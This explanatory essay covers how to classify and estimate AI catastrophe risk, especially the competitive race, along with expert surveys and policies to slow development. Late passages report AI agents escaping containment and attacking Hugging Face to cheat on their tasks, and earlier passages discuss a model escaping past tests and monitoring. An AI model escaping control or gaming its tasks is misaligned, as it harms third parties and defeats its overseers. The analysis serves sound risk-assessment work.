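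The no-fault test has a similar weakness, because it isn't obvious what an operator "wants". In the discussion of *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes two countries at war that each tell a very capable AI system to win, even if that means killing enemies and bystanders. Between them, the systems kill everyone. Byrnes calls this neither an accident nor misuse, since both systems did what the generals asked.

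Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers intended human extinction. He suggested thinking of an intention as an incomplete specification, which leaves most of what someone wants unsaid. Both systems were misaligned if the generals' unspoken wish to survive counts as part of what they wanted, but neither was if only their orders count.

An assessor can settle such cases by choosing a definition, but that doesn't add the harm to the estimate. Suppose a company estimates its misalignment risk by testing whether its models follow instructions. The estimate won't include a war between obedient systems, even if the company defines that war as misalignment. Before deciding that an existing row covers a path to catastrophe, the assessor should check whether the people who estimated that row considered the path.

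### Aligned with one person or with everyone

Gradual loss of influence raises the same problem on a larger scale. Two farmers might draw water from the same underground source, each using an AI system that manages irrigation exactly as its owner wishes, and together the systems could pump the source dry. Each system is aligned with its farmer but not with the valley as a whole. Someone who calls this misalignment can also apply the term to an AI economy that serves every owner but fails humanity as a whole.

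Critch and Krueger provide terms for the difference. They describe the use of AI as delegation, in which people give a task to a machine. The number of people comes first and the number of AI systems second:

| Form of delegation | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Single/single | A farmer has one irrigation system |
| Single/multi | A farmer has separate systems for water, crops and sales |
| Multi/single | A village shares one irrigation system |
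| Multi/multi | Many farmers, each with their own systems, share the water |

A company or government can count as a single person here if it is united enough. Delegation succeeds only if people understand what the AI will do, can tell it what they want, and can regain control if either of these fails. Each farmer may manage all of this with their own system, but neither can predict what the two systems will do together or switch off the other farmer's system.

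Critch and Krueger expect powerful AI to move quickly from single/single delegation (one person, one AI system) to multi/multi delegation (many people, many systems), a prediction they call the multiplicity thesis. They reason that other people will want a share of any system that is very useful to its owner, the developer will want to sell copies, and competitors will try to build their own. If they are right, solving alignment for one user would soon leave the world with many aligned systems working for people who disagree.

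"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" doesn't predict how badly this would go. One hopeful precedent it mentions is the treaty against gases that damage the ozone layer, which governments signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. It also cites a worrying one, the 2010 stock market crash, in which competing firms' trading programs were involved. In a thought experiment, half of humanity suddenly becomes able to think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase before anyone had worked out new rules. The paper concludes that it would be wise to prepare for multi/multi delegation before the world needs it.

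They include an economy run by AI companies among the routes to misaligned AI that people can't stop, even though no single group would have developed that economy. Shah and colleagues, citing their report, put most failures of multi/multi alignment under structural risk, so the two papers would classify the same disaster differently.

The broader meaning of misalignment is legitimate but less useful to engineers. If a system is misaligned whenever it helps to produce something humanity doesn't want, then a power station that obeys the law and warms the climate is misaligned too, and an engineer could no longer use the word to identify which machine to repair. An assessor who uses the broader meaning should at least separate systems that disobey their owners from obedient systems that do harm together, because a developer acting alone can fix only the first problem.

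### Who answers for the harm

Critch and Russell sort harms to society by accountability rather than by whether an AI system was misaligned. They ask whether a united group created the technology, whether that group expected it to have a major impact, whether it expected the technology to be risky, whether it intended harm, and whether it was acting for a state. The first "no" among the first four questions determines the type of risk. If all four answers are "yes", the last question separates criminals from states.

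| Type | Who created the AI | Where the four cases might fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No united group that is mainly accountable | Gradual loss of influence; a war that arises between two sides' systems |
| 2. Bigger than expected | A group that expected no major impact | None |
| 3. Worse than expected | A group that expected a major impact but no substantial risk | A rushed release by a company that trusted its tests |
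| 4. Wilful indifference | A group that knew about the risk but did not intend harm | A rushed release by a company that ignored its tests |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | Criminals who intended harm | None |
| 6. State weaponization | A state that built AI for war or policing | The same war, if one side's weapon takes the blame |

The scheme has no type for a race, although competition could contribute to almost any of the types it lists. It separates rushed releases by companies that were honestly mistaken from those by companies that had seen the test results and gone ahead anyway. A single category for misalignment would combine the two, but they call for different remedies, because better tests might help the first kind of company but not the second.

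It handles the attack on a rival's AI project badly because all the questions are about the AI's creators. The people who built the targeted system may have been careful, and those who fired the missiles didn't build any AI. An assessor could classify the case as wilful indifference if the project's leaders knew they might provoke a war, but that classification ignores the attacker.

Critch and Russell designed the questions so that every harm caused by AI falls under some type. They warn that covering every harm doesn't make a scheme useful, since dividing disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover everything. In their view, a scheme is useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful measures.

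The first type is easy to confuse with the single-change test, but somebody may have been able to prevent a harm even if nobody is accountable for it. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how responsibility can spread across so many teams and managers that no one has to answer for a harmful outcome. One engineer in such a company might still have been able to stop the release. The paper also describes people shifting blame onto others. A company that calls its disaster "structural" may be describing the incentives accurately or making an excuse.

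### Malice, incompetence and incentives

Some of the people who helped popularize the idea of structural risk doubt that it should be a category at all. Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, describe it mainly as a perspective on how incentives lead even competent and well-meaning people to do harm. Any risk can be examined this way, including accidents and misuse. So they think it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, and that it is better to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk.

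They do think some risks involve neither malice nor incompetence. One is that companies and armed forces could gradually hand control to AI because they must keep up with their competitors. Another is that AI could help a state locate its rivals' nuclear weapons. Both would pass the no-fault test. But they also discuss the 2018 Uber crash, which involved bad engineering as well as bad incentives.

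In a later comment, Clarke went further, saying that the categories mostly add confusion because disasters often come from a complicated mixture of malice, incompetence and incentives. It is unclear what it would mean for a risk to be "mostly" about incentives, and therefore structural. Grey and Segerie give this some support, saying that many of the more than 1,600 AI risks in an earlier version of the MIT repository don't fit neatly into one category.

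Krueger, who had written the earlier report with Critch, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from similar observations. He thinks most of the existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. He objects to dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse. "Accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable, when developers may have known about the danger and carried on. "Misuse" suggests that someone wanted to destroy the world, and almost nobody does. He argues that people more often accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

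Several readers disagreed about what "accident" implies. Rohin Shah, first author of Google DeepMind's paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 Max crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that suggested nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger agreed this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

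A reply to Clarke and Whittlestone suggested using finer distinctions from the law. A person may intend a harm, know that it will follow as a side effect, knowingly risk it, fail to notice a danger they should have noticed, or have had no way of knowing about the danger. These distinctions work well for the rushed release, because a company that ships a model after its own staff warn of a serious danger has been reckless, whatever its competitors were doing. They work less well for gradual loss of influence, where each company's contribution may be too small to count as reckless.

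Calling a risk "structural" can also obscure whether the structure causes the risk or only amplifies a fault that started it. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, examines organizations that rely on language models for difficult decisions about the future. The models may be bad at this, and it can be hard to tell, so people come to trust them too much and check them less. Others see the models being used and start using them too. Pilditch calls the result a structural risk, but says it begins with the misuse of AI tools, by which he means careless rather than malicious use. The incentives and feedback amplify that initial error.

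The category may still be useful. Doctors distinguish infections from injuries, although an infected wound is both, because the two need different treatments. A reader called zeshen made a similar point to Krueger, using guns as an example. Better safety rules can prevent someone from mistaking a real gun for a stage prop, laws and security can prevent school shootings, and better relations between countries can prevent wars. Krueger answered that AI is very unlike a gun, and that the distinction between accident and misuse helps only in very limited contexts.

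The comparison with a gun is imperfect because an AI system could choose its own targets, and a single attack could combine its owner's bad intentions, its developer's mistakes and its own unwanted aims. Shah and colleagues allow for such mixtures and recommend using the measures for each area that applies. For a false alarm in an arms race, that would mean both better sensors and talks between the two governments. Both could proceed without agreement on whether the war would be a mistake or a structural harm.

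## Counting the race once in a risk estimate

An assessor who wants a single figure for the total risk has to put an accidental war in only one category, because a war that appears in two rows of the table counts twice. The same goes for a stolen model or a rogue AI that a race made more likely.

### How the double count happens

Suppose an assessor estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years, first with the race as it is and then without its pressure to move faster than anyone would alone. The figures are invented.

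| Path to catastrophe | With the race | Without the race | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | 3% | 2% | 1 |
| Accident | 2% | 1% | 1 |
| Rogue AI | 8% | 4% | 4 |
| Paths that only the race creates | 2% | 0% | 2 |
| At least one catastrophe | 14.3% | 6.9% | 7.4 |

The bottom row assumes that the paths are independent, so one catastrophe makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one is then 1 minus the chance of avoiding them all. With the race, that is

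1 − (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.92 × 0.98),

or 14.3 per cent. Without the race, it is

1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.96),

or 6.9 per cent. The race's counterfactual contribution is the difference, 7.4 percentage points. (The differences in the four rows add up to 8, because simple addition counts any future with two catastrophes twice.)

Suppose the assessor starts with a table that has rows only for misuse, accidents and rogue AI. A colleague says the race contributes 7.4 points, so the assessor adds a row for it. The total becomes 3 + 2 + 8 + 7.4, or 20.4 per cent, which is about six points too high.

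About 5.7 of the 7.4 points were already in the table, because they come from the race making the first three paths more likely. The estimate of 8 per cent for rogue AI, for example, includes the 4 points that the race added to it. Only about 1.7 points come from paths that the table had left out. The remaining half a point of error comes from adding the rows instead of combining them.

The mistake is easy to make because every number in the sum is correct, and a reader who sees four percentages in a column will assume they measure the same kind of thing. The first three measure the risk from different ways a catastrophe might begin, while the fourth measures how much lower the risk would be without the race.

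### Two ways to get the right total

One sound method is to sort catastrophes by proximate cause and enter each in only one row. A theft by terrorists goes under misuse, even if a rushed company's poor security made it possible. The race gets a row only for paths that no other row covers, such as a war in which both sides' weapons obey their operators. In the invented example, the rows are 3, 2, 8 and 2 per cent, which combine to 14.3 per cent. Chin models catastrophic risks as pathways with several stages, which makes this sorting easier because a race can be an early stage without determining how the later stages are classified.

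This method suits a risk register because a biologist can estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic in the world as it is, without imagining what AI companies would do if they had no rivals. However, it makes the race look minor. The race's row shows 2 per cent, the same as accidents, although removing the race would cut the total by more than half. An extra column for the race's share of each row, like the last column in the table above, would fix this as long as nobody adds its figures to those in the other columns.

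The other method starts with the risk that would exist without a race, 6.9 per cent, and adds the race's contribution of 7.4 percentage points. This is more useful to someone deciding how much effort to put into reducing competition. A foreign ministry considering a treaty needs to know the most the treaty could achieve, which a list of proximate causes doesn't show.

The second method is harder to do well because nobody has seen the world without the race, so the assessor has to say what would replace it. A single company with no rivals might test its models for longer, or it might become complacent. The race's contribution could even be negative in some rows. For instance, if Rinehart is right that competition has improved alignment tools, part of the risk in the rogue AI row might be higher without the race.

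When an assessor uses both methods, the totals should match. If they don't, the assessor has probably counted something twice or left something out.

When a risk has more than one amplifier, their contributions can overlap. Suppose the 8 per cent risk of rogue AI depends on both the race and weak regulation. Without the race it would be 4 per cent, with strong regulation 3 per cent, and with both changes 2 per cent. The race then contributes 4 points and weak regulation contributes 5, for a total of 9, which is more than the whole risk. Both figures are correct, but they overlap because some of the risk needs both causes, so removing either one would prevent it. An assessor can report the two contributions side by side but should never add them together.

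### Why the hazards rise together

The total of 14.3 per cent assumes independence, which a race gives good reason to doubt. If competition becomes fiercer, companies may spend less on security, testing and alignment at the same time.

Suppose the assessor thinks the race is equally likely to be mild or fierce. The invented figures below give the same averages as before.

| | Mild race | Fierce race | Average |
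| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Accident | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Rogue AI | 2% | 14% | 8% |
| Paths that only the race creates | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| At least one catastrophe | 4.0% | 23.9% | 13.9% |
| Two or more catastrophes | 0.05% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

If the assessor had treated the four averages as independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would have been 14.3 per cent and the chance of two or more 0.7 per cent. Allowing for the shared cause lowers the first figure slightly and raises the second by about half, because catastrophes are concentrated in the world with a fierce race, which leaves slightly more futures with none. A future with two catastrophes could be much more than twice as bad as a future with one, because a government dealing with a pandemic has fewer people to spare for a rogue AI.

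The total changes little here, and it would change fairly little however the four paths were related, because the chance of at least one catastrophe must lie between 8 per cent, the largest row, and 15 per cent, the sum of the rows. But the average of 13.9 per cent combines two worlds with very different risks, and an assessor who learns which one we are in should change every row. For example, news that a company has cut its safety tests to beat a rival is also a reason to worry about its security. An assessor who treats the rows as independent has no reason to make that connection.

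### How engineers handle a shared cause

Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because backup equipment is useful only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the equipment it backs up. The textbook *Risk Assessment* calls the dependency between two components positive if the failure of one makes the other more likely to fail. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao et al., 2022) defines a common-cause failure as one in which two or more components fail together because of a shared cause and something that couples them. For example, the shared cause might be a bad batch of oil, and two pumps might be coupled by a maintenance schedule that gives both of them the oil on the same day.

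The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures comes from the shared cause. Suppose each of two pumps has a 1 per cent chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If β is 10 per cent, the shared cause disables both pumps 10 times in 10,000, and separate faults disable both another 0.8 times. The total is about 11 times in 10,000, so adding the second pump cuts the risk by a factor of about 9 instead of 100.

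The model also avoids double counting. It splits each pump's 1 per cent into 0.9 points for the pump's own faults and 0.1 for the shared cause, so each pump still fails 1 per cent of the time. An assessor can split the 8 per cent for rogue AI in the same way, into 4 points that would exist without the race and 4 that the race adds. The first example counted the race twice because it left the 8 per cent whole and then added the race's share again.

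A shared cause made a much bigger difference to the pumps than to the four paths to catastrophe, because both pumps have to fail before anything goes wrong, whereas any one of the paths is enough. Many AI safeguards resemble the pumps. Suppose a dangerous model can escape only if its developer's tests and monitoring system both miss the problem. A company in a hurry might cut short the work on both, so an assessor who simply multiplied the two failure rates could badly underestimate the risk of rogue AI, even before combining it with the other rows.

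The shared cause can be a working practice as well as a physical fault. *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment* (Kelly, Shen and colleagues, 2010) considers how to assess the risk when equipment has failed and a process such as maintenance was also deficient. If poor maintenance broke one pump at a plant, its operators have good reason to check every other pump the same team maintains. Likewise, if an AI company skipped one check to meet a deadline, an investigator should ask what else it skipped.

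Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants treat common-cause failures as important contributors to risk, and mostly model them with more detailed methods than the beta factor. An assessor of AI risk can borrow the engineers' habit of splitting a risk by cause, but not their values for β. Those values come from records of parts such as pumps, which are similar to each other and fail often enough for engineers to keep records. Misuse and rogue AI are very different from each other, and there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

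### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to real figures for such a table. It reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on the 24 risks in the MIT repository, one of which is competitive dynamics. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

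For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The experts rated only risks in which they had declared some expertise, so the figures for competitive dynamics come from 68 experts.

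The five risks with the highest average severity were as follows.

| Risk | Experts in that field | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
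| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, a global collapse of democracy, or the collapse of infrastructure across several countries. Under the study's instructions, which MIT FutureTech has put online, experts were to use the highest level that applied if several kinds of harm were possible. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore be a catastrophe. The 16.6 per cent for competitive dynamics covers all these kinds of harm, so an assessment that counts only deaths can't use it as the chance that an AI race kills a million people.

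Competitive dynamics tied for first on average severity but came fourth of these five on the chance of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the average scores harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and weights each score by its probability. This treats every step between levels as the same size. A risk that was certain to kill a few dozen people would score 3, and so would one with an even chance of doing almost nothing or killing a million. For anyone concerned with catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is therefore more informative than the ranking by average severity.

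The whole panel also seems to have worried less about competition than the specialists did. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices, though it tied for first on severity. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent. The difference may be because people tend to name the harm they fear rather than the pressure behind it, or because specialists tend to think their own risk especially serious.

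Pragmatic mitigations reduced the estimate for competitive dynamics by about ten points, to 7 per cent. That is a larger proportional fall than for the three other risks in the table with an exact figure for both scenarios. But those ten points don't measure how much risk the race adds, because the race continues in the second scenario, which also includes measures against all the other risks. Saeri and his colleagues deliberately kept the scenario's description short, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

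### Why the 24 figures have no meaningful sum

The survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, and more than 5 per cent to each of the others. Adding them gives more than 210 per cent, which is impossible for a single probability. Treating them as independent doesn't help much. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

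1 − 0.9^18,

or about 85 per cent. If the same few disasters accounted for most of the figures, the chance could be as low as 21.5 per cent, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. The survey can't show which is closer to the truth. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask about that and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

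Some overlap is almost unavoidable because the repository's definition of competitive dynamics includes the release of unsafe systems, so an expert estimating the harm will usually have to imagine an unsafe system causing it. Suppose a company in a race, under weak rules, releases a misaligned model that can carry out devastating cyberattacks. That disaster could fit under competitive dynamics (estimated at roughly 17 per cent), governance failure (14), misalignment (17) and dangerous capabilities (22). Adding the four estimates would give about 70 per cent for what might be one event.

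In written comments, some experts traced the same harms back through several rows. One raised their estimate for competitive dynamics after deciding that severe harms could "be traced back to bad competitive dynamics", such as cutting corners on safety. Another put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40 per cent and called such failure a direct cause of racing and unsafe releases. This could be the same chain of events, starting one step earlier.

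The overlap also appears in harms that have already happened. One expert cited the death of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot as evidence about competitive dynamics, because competition pushes companies to keep users engaged. Another cited suicides linked to AI companions as evidence about the loss of human agency. Both connections are reasonable, but if each expert adds such deaths to their own row, the total will be too high.

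Competition also affects other rows. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, suggests that some risks may remain high despite mitigation partly because companies and countries are competing. PPC Land, a marketing news site, makes a similar point about environmental harm, since the race also speeds up the building of data centres. The estimates for these risks may therefore already include some of the race's effect, and an assessor who adds 16.6 points for competition may count that part twice.

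The paper is not entirely consistent about whether its 24 categories overlap. Its supplement says they were meant to be mutually exclusive, but a footnote in the main text says the MIT team put each risk in the most relevant category without treating the categories as mutually exclusive. The footnote gives the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which could belong in two categories. The footnote is more convincing, because filing each description under its best heading is a sensible way to organize a database but doesn't stop two groups of experts from thinking of the same disaster.

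### How much weight the estimates can bear

The 68 specialists in competitive dynamics may not represent AI experts in general. The researchers recruited people through invitations, referrals and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they could track through direct invitations and referrals, 163 completed the survey. People who worry about AI risk were probably more likely to take part, and most participants were from Europe or North America.

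Knowing a subject well doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. Saeri and colleagues cite research which found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with strong forecasting records do. Two earlier forecasting projects put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. Those figures are far lower than 16.6 per cent, partly because the projects defined catastrophe much more strictly, in one case with a threshold of around 800 million deaths. Without forecasts for the same events, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from the forecasters.

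The researchers also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose standard, since it would allow a true figure of less than 2 per cent where the experts gave 16.6. The reported interval of 12.0 to 21.6 per cent does not rule out an error that large, because it reflects only how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, and all of them could be too worried or too relaxed.

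The survey didn't ask how likely a catastrophe would be without the source of each risk. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results online, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk and not just AI. If they would barely change, he suggested, people might be associating AI with dangers that would exist anyway. The same question applies to competition. An expert might give a 16.6 per cent chance of a catastrophe that involves a race and still think that most of that risk would remain without the race.

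A better survey for this purpose would ask the same people for the chance of any AI catastrophe, and then for the chance if developers and states were under no pressure to race. The difference would be their estimate of the race's contribution. The survey could also ask them to divide the first figure among proximate causes, assigning each catastrophe to only one. The answers would still be guesses, but an assessor could combine them without counting anything twice.

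The existing survey shows that a group of people who study competition in AI consider it about as serious as weapons or dangerous capabilities, which is a good reason to investigate it. But the survey doesn't provide a number that an assessor can put beside estimates for misuse and rogue AI.

### What goes missing when the race does

An assessor can safely leave the race out to avoid double counting only if the other rows already include its effects and no path to catastrophe depends on the race alone. In the first example, deleting the race's own row lowers the total from 14.3 to 12.5 per cent. If the assessor also estimates misuse, accidents and rogue AI as though developers would take all the time they needed, the total falls to 6.9 per cent, less than half the correct figure.

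A risk estimate can leave out the effect of competition without anyone deciding to ignore it. If a safety team bases its estimate of accidents on a testing plan that managers usually cut short under pressure from rivals, the estimate assumes more testing than the company usually does.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found that almost none of 200 large companies publicly acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk, although the experts in the Delphi study had rated it among the most severe. The paper covered 539 documents from the 100 largest companies in the world by stock market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. It counted any statement that recognized one of the 24 risks in the MIT repository as an acknowledgement, even if the company didn't say what it was doing about the risk. Discrimination, privacy, fraud, cyberattacks and the devaluation of human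 creativity made up over half of all acknowledgements.

A company may consider a risk that its annual report doesn't mention. Many of these companies only use AI and have little influence over the race to build it. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers because they were not publicly traded when the researchers selected companies. But the results suggest that a list of AI risks drawn from company reports would probably leave out competition.

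Companies do write about competition as a danger to themselves. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of US annual filings which found that the AI risks companies discussed were mainly legal and competitive. A company might warn its investors, for example, that it could fall behind in AI. The same fear might lead it to release a product too early and endanger other people, but that danger is easy to miss in a document written for shareholders.

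Leaving out the shared cause can also make the wrong remedies look best. In the invented example, a perfect defence against misuse would lower the total risk from 14.3 to 11.6 per cent, and preventing every accident as well would lower it to 9.8 per cent. Ending the race would lower it to 6.9 per cent without completely solving either problem. Only eliminating rogue AI entirely would lower it as much, to 6.8 per cent. An assessor who lists only misuse, accidents and rogue AI cannot compare these remedies with ending the race, even if all three estimates are correct.

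## Choosing measures that act on competition itself

Governments and companies can change what makes AI competitors hurry, even though nobody can order the race to stop. Someone who studied only misuse might recommend tighter security, and someone who studied only rogue AI might recommend more alignment research. Neither would have much reason to suggest a profit-sharing contract, a change in competition law or a way for rivals to inspect each other's work. People think of those measures when they ask why a company that understands the danger goes ahead anyway. This is the practical case for listing the race as its own category, and it holds even if the race only makes other risks worse.

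These measures can change how much competitors lose by rushing, how far they trust each other, how much the winner gains, or how many competitors there are. Experts in the Delphi survey expected cost-effective measures to cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, though the survey did not specify the measures, so the experts had to imagine them.

### When a careful company stays careful

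Askell, Brundage and Hadfield describe five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is that companies trust their rivals to be careful too. The other four are that companies gain a lot when all of them are careful, lose little by being careful alone, gain little by rushing alone, and suffer when they all rush.

Take the two AI companies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a careful company loses 1 or 8 and a rushing company loses nothing or 3, depending on whether its rival is careful or rushes. Suppose a government fines any company that rushes an amount *F*, and let *p* be the chance, in one company's opinion, that its rival will be careful. The company does better by being careful if

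*p* > (5 − *F*)/4.

| Fine for rushing | How sure a company must be that its rival will be careful |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No amount of trust is enough |
| 1.5 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 25% |
| More than 5 | It does better by being careful whatever the rival does |

A fine therefore has to be large to work between enemies, but it can be small between companies that already trust each other. The formula is the same if a company that rushes past a careful rival pays *F* to the rival instead of the government. Two companies could write such a payment into a contract, as long as a court will enforce it and they sign before either knows it will win.

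### Raising the cost of rushing

Safety rules that apply to every company, like those for new drugs, remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful. A company might therefore sensibly lobby for a rule that it would never follow alone.

Such rules are hard to write. OpenAI has proposed a US federal framework that includes evaluations of severe risks, transparency reports, outside audits and a safety condition on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that these obligations have to come in sequence and that the proposal doesn't state their prerequisites. For instance, an auditor needs a standard to check a company against before an audit means much.

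Rivals also need to know what the rules are, because a company can't take much reassurance from a competitor's compliance with rules it hasn't read. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models in early August 2026 but declined to publish it.

Liability penalizes companies only after they cause harm, so it misses those that took risks and were lucky. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. Ordinary damages for an incident that did so little harm would cost a large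 company almost nothing. To deter the next one, a government would have to penalize near misses as well, which might tempt companies to hide them.

### Giving rivals reasons to trust each other

A promise to be careful changes a rival's behaviour only if the rival believes it. Verification can help by letting an outsider check whether a company or country is keeping its promise. Large data centres are fairly easy to find and count, but it is much harder to check from outside whether a company is using them to train a new model, test an old one or automate its research.

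Even when a company cooperates, its models' capabilities may be hard to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. An agreement to stop at a certain level of capability would be difficult to enforce if evaluators couldn't tell when a model had reached it.

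Shared incident reports are less demanding. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research published a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack so that other developers could look for the same fault in their own systems. Amodei admits that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own. If only one company reports its failures, its competitors can use them against it. This disadvantage shrinks if every company has to report, and each then learns something about how candid the others are.

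### Making the prize smaller

Companies could promise in advance to share any enormous profits from AI, so that a company would lose less by coming second. A government could tax such profits to similar effect. Both measures would reduce the reward for rushing without requiring anyone to inspect a model.

Sharing profits works best when money is the prize. A share of the dividends won't reassure a government that fears military domination, but such a government might accept other benefits, such as access to the most advanced medical AI, in return for restraint. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons similarly get help with civilian nuclear technology. But if a small technical edge almost guarantees victory, as in one case of Polborn's model, developers abandon restraint even for a small prize, so sharing profits would do little.

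### Reducing the number of competitors

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A merger would have a similar effect, as would a joint project in which several governments pooled their researchers and computers.

Going from five competitors to two might not make a race safer. Models of safety races disagree about whether more competitors increase the danger, and in Polborn's model two can be the worst number. A single project would remove the race among its members, but it would also leave no competitor to expose its mistakes by doing better. Whoever controlled it might gain more power than any company or government has now. An assessor who recommends a joint project to reduce the risk from racing should therefore raise the estimated risk that the people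 in charge will misuse it, unless the plan includes strong limits on them.

### Four companies agree to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the automation of AI research. They warned that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace. The statement did not specify when anyone should use these tools to slow down.

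Amodei went further on 12 September and proposed slowing the improvement of AI models, both because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, since researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. They could learn far more from current models, so an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. His version of "pacing" lets companies keep training models, but with enough time for them to make each one safe and for outsiders to confirm it.

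His plan has three steps.

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. They check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance without checks. Amodei says some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
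- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours, although Hassabis said the details still needed work. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would bring in evaluators with similar access, but endorsing the essay does not commit anyone to a particular speed.

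The endorsements also did little to change the companies' incentives. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, since none wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. Investors can punish a company for restraint long before its rivals do. AI stocks fell in the days after the essay. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, although Altman said that OpenAI would delay its sale because of safety concerns.

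OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He hopes it will be a first stage.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. The figure comes from METR, which compared progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate shows how much a company would have to change to return to its earlier pace, but it can't show whether Anthropic slowed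 down after Amodei's essay, because most of the faster period came before it.

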